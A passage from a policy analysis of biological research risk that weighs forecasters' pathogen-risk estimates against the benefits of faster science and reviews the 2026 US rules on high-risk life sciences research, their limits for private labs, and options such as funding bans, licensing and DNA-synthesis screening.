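Both groups' estimates of d are below the break-even point, so on this measure science is worth the risk. The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less certain, because extinction would also destroy whatever future generations might have had. On the experts' estimate, an extra year of danger carries a 0.0228% chance of losing the whole future. The expected loss is about 2% of one year's welfare if that future is worth 100 years of today's welfare, and more than two years' welfare if it is worth 10,000 years. In one version of Clancy's model,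 someone who accepts the experts' forecasts and values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want faster science. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate would have to value the future vastly more to reach the same conclusion.

Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. They also came closer to predicting the result of the trial with novices, but one trial in 2025 is weak evidence of who can predict the next few decades, and fourteen experts is a very small sample.

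The study fits cheap cognition imperfectly because it examines a speedup of the present kind of science, whereas cheap cognition could also increase d by letting more people attempt dangerous work. On the experts' figures, d would have to triple to reach the break-even point. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues thought that a fivefold improvement among novices would roughly double the risk of a major outbreak, which falls short of that tripling. The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different respondents and covered different events. It also leaves out extinction.

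There is also a case for going faster, because if science has to pass through a dangerous period to reach a safer one, speeding up could shorten the dangerous period. Both groups in the tournament expected the yearly risk from engineered pathogens to fall after 2050, perhaps because defences will improve. The experts' forecasts imply that between 2030 and 2050, the risk of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity is about 0.35% a year. That adds up to 6.8% over twenty years and 3.4% over ten. But if doing research twice as fast also doubles the yearly risk, the shorter period is no safer.

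### The American rules since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for an end to dangerous gain-of-function research. Agencies suspended federally funded projects that might qualify. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) puts the number at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set the permanent rules in July 2026. It replaces a 2024 policy that relied more on lists of pathogens, along with the older policies behind it. The new policy bans federal funding for research on any biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. These outcomes include making the agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it evade immunity, drugs or tests, and bringing back an extinct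 pathogen. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which scientists would build from mirror images of the molecules in natural life and could in theory threaten all natural life.

Research that only might lead to one of these outcomes can still get federal money, but a new independent board has to review it first. The board should normally decide within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency or for national security. Scientists must assess their own proposals and certify the result, and the board can audit up to a quarter of those who say the rules don't apply. Scientists or institutions that violate the rules can lose their current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

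The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026. The suspensions from 2025 remain in place until agencies issue their guidance and set up the reviews.

NIH (2026) has proposed extending its biosafety rules from genetic engineering to research with biohazards in general, including unmodified organisms that cause human disease. Compliance would remain a condition of grants from NIH, the main American funder of medical research.

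### Whether the rules reach private research

The July policy works mainly through federal funding. According to the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require new legislation. A government working group is looking at ways to cover privately funded work.

The policy does cover some private projects. A university that receives any federal money for the life sciences must check all its research in the field, whoever pays for it, and report risky projects each year. A laboratory without federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, although not doing so could count against it if it later applies for federal money. The Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, also applies to private laboratories, but it covers only the agents on its list.

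The penalties also depend on federal money. A university that receives $300 million a year for the life sciences could lose $1.5 billion over five years, while a start-up that has never had a grant could lose only the chance of getting one. If AI lowers the cost of a project from $2 million to $700,000, a small company or a single rich donor may be able to pay for it without public money. Cuts to public research budgets would weaken the rules further, because institutions would have less to lose.

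Private demand for gain-of-function research is probably small, since a company can seldom sell the knowledge that a virus might become more dangerous. But even with little demand, if many groups can each decide alone whether to do the research, one that underestimates the risk may go ahead, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

The policy exempts purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. A scientist may use AI to design a new organism, but the policy applies once she proposes to make it. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration chose to monitor AI in biology instead of banning its use. The exemption protects much useful research, and physical work is easier to regulate. But the exemption fits awkwardly with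 the rest of the policy, which counts dangerous information among the harms it is meant to prevent.

### Funding bans, licensing and screening

A funding ban needs no new law and can start quickly. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argues that some research is too risky for anyone to pursue, and taxpayers can reasonably refuse to pay for it. If the public sector does most of the dangerous work, a ban also removes most of the danger.

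Scientists object mainly to this policy's breadth. The American Society for Microbiology says it will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, and would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. Huxiu quotes Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, as saying the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Even Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the wording is so vague that the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict.

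Clancy quotes a broader objection from the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can keep them apart for long. A ban may also move research to private or foreign laboratories, where American reviewers can't see it.

Licensing would require permission for defined kinds of risky work, whoever pays for it. This would close the gap in the funding rules. It is also the most direct answer to the unilateralist's curse, because a group couldn't proceed on its own judgment alone. Licenses could require containment too, so that a group couldn't save money by skipping it.

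A licensing system would need an act of Congress and good definitions. If 10 of 1,000 applications were dangerous, a reviewer who stopped 99% of those and wrongly stopped 10% of the others would block about 10 dangerous projects and 99 harmless ones. Some of those 99 might have led to vaccines. Requiring licences for a narrower category of research would reduce such losses but make it easier for dangerous projects to fall outside the category. Cheaper research cognition makes this trade-off worse if it produces many more applications for the same number of reviewers.

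Screening means that companies making DNA to order check what is being ordered and who is ordering it. In June 2026, technology executives and scientists, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, urged American lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping. They warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach. Screening controls access to a material that AI can't replace, and it covers private customers as well as public ones. The executives also have an interest in this solution, because it puts the duty on DNA suppliers instead of AI companies.

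The main weakness of screening is that customers can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, possibly in another country, so it works best if nearly all suppliers take part. Screening also does little to stop a respected laboratory that has a legitimate reason to order the material but is overconfident in its own safety. The unilateralist's curse describes this kind of laboratory, and stopping it would take a licensing requirement or an outside reviewer.
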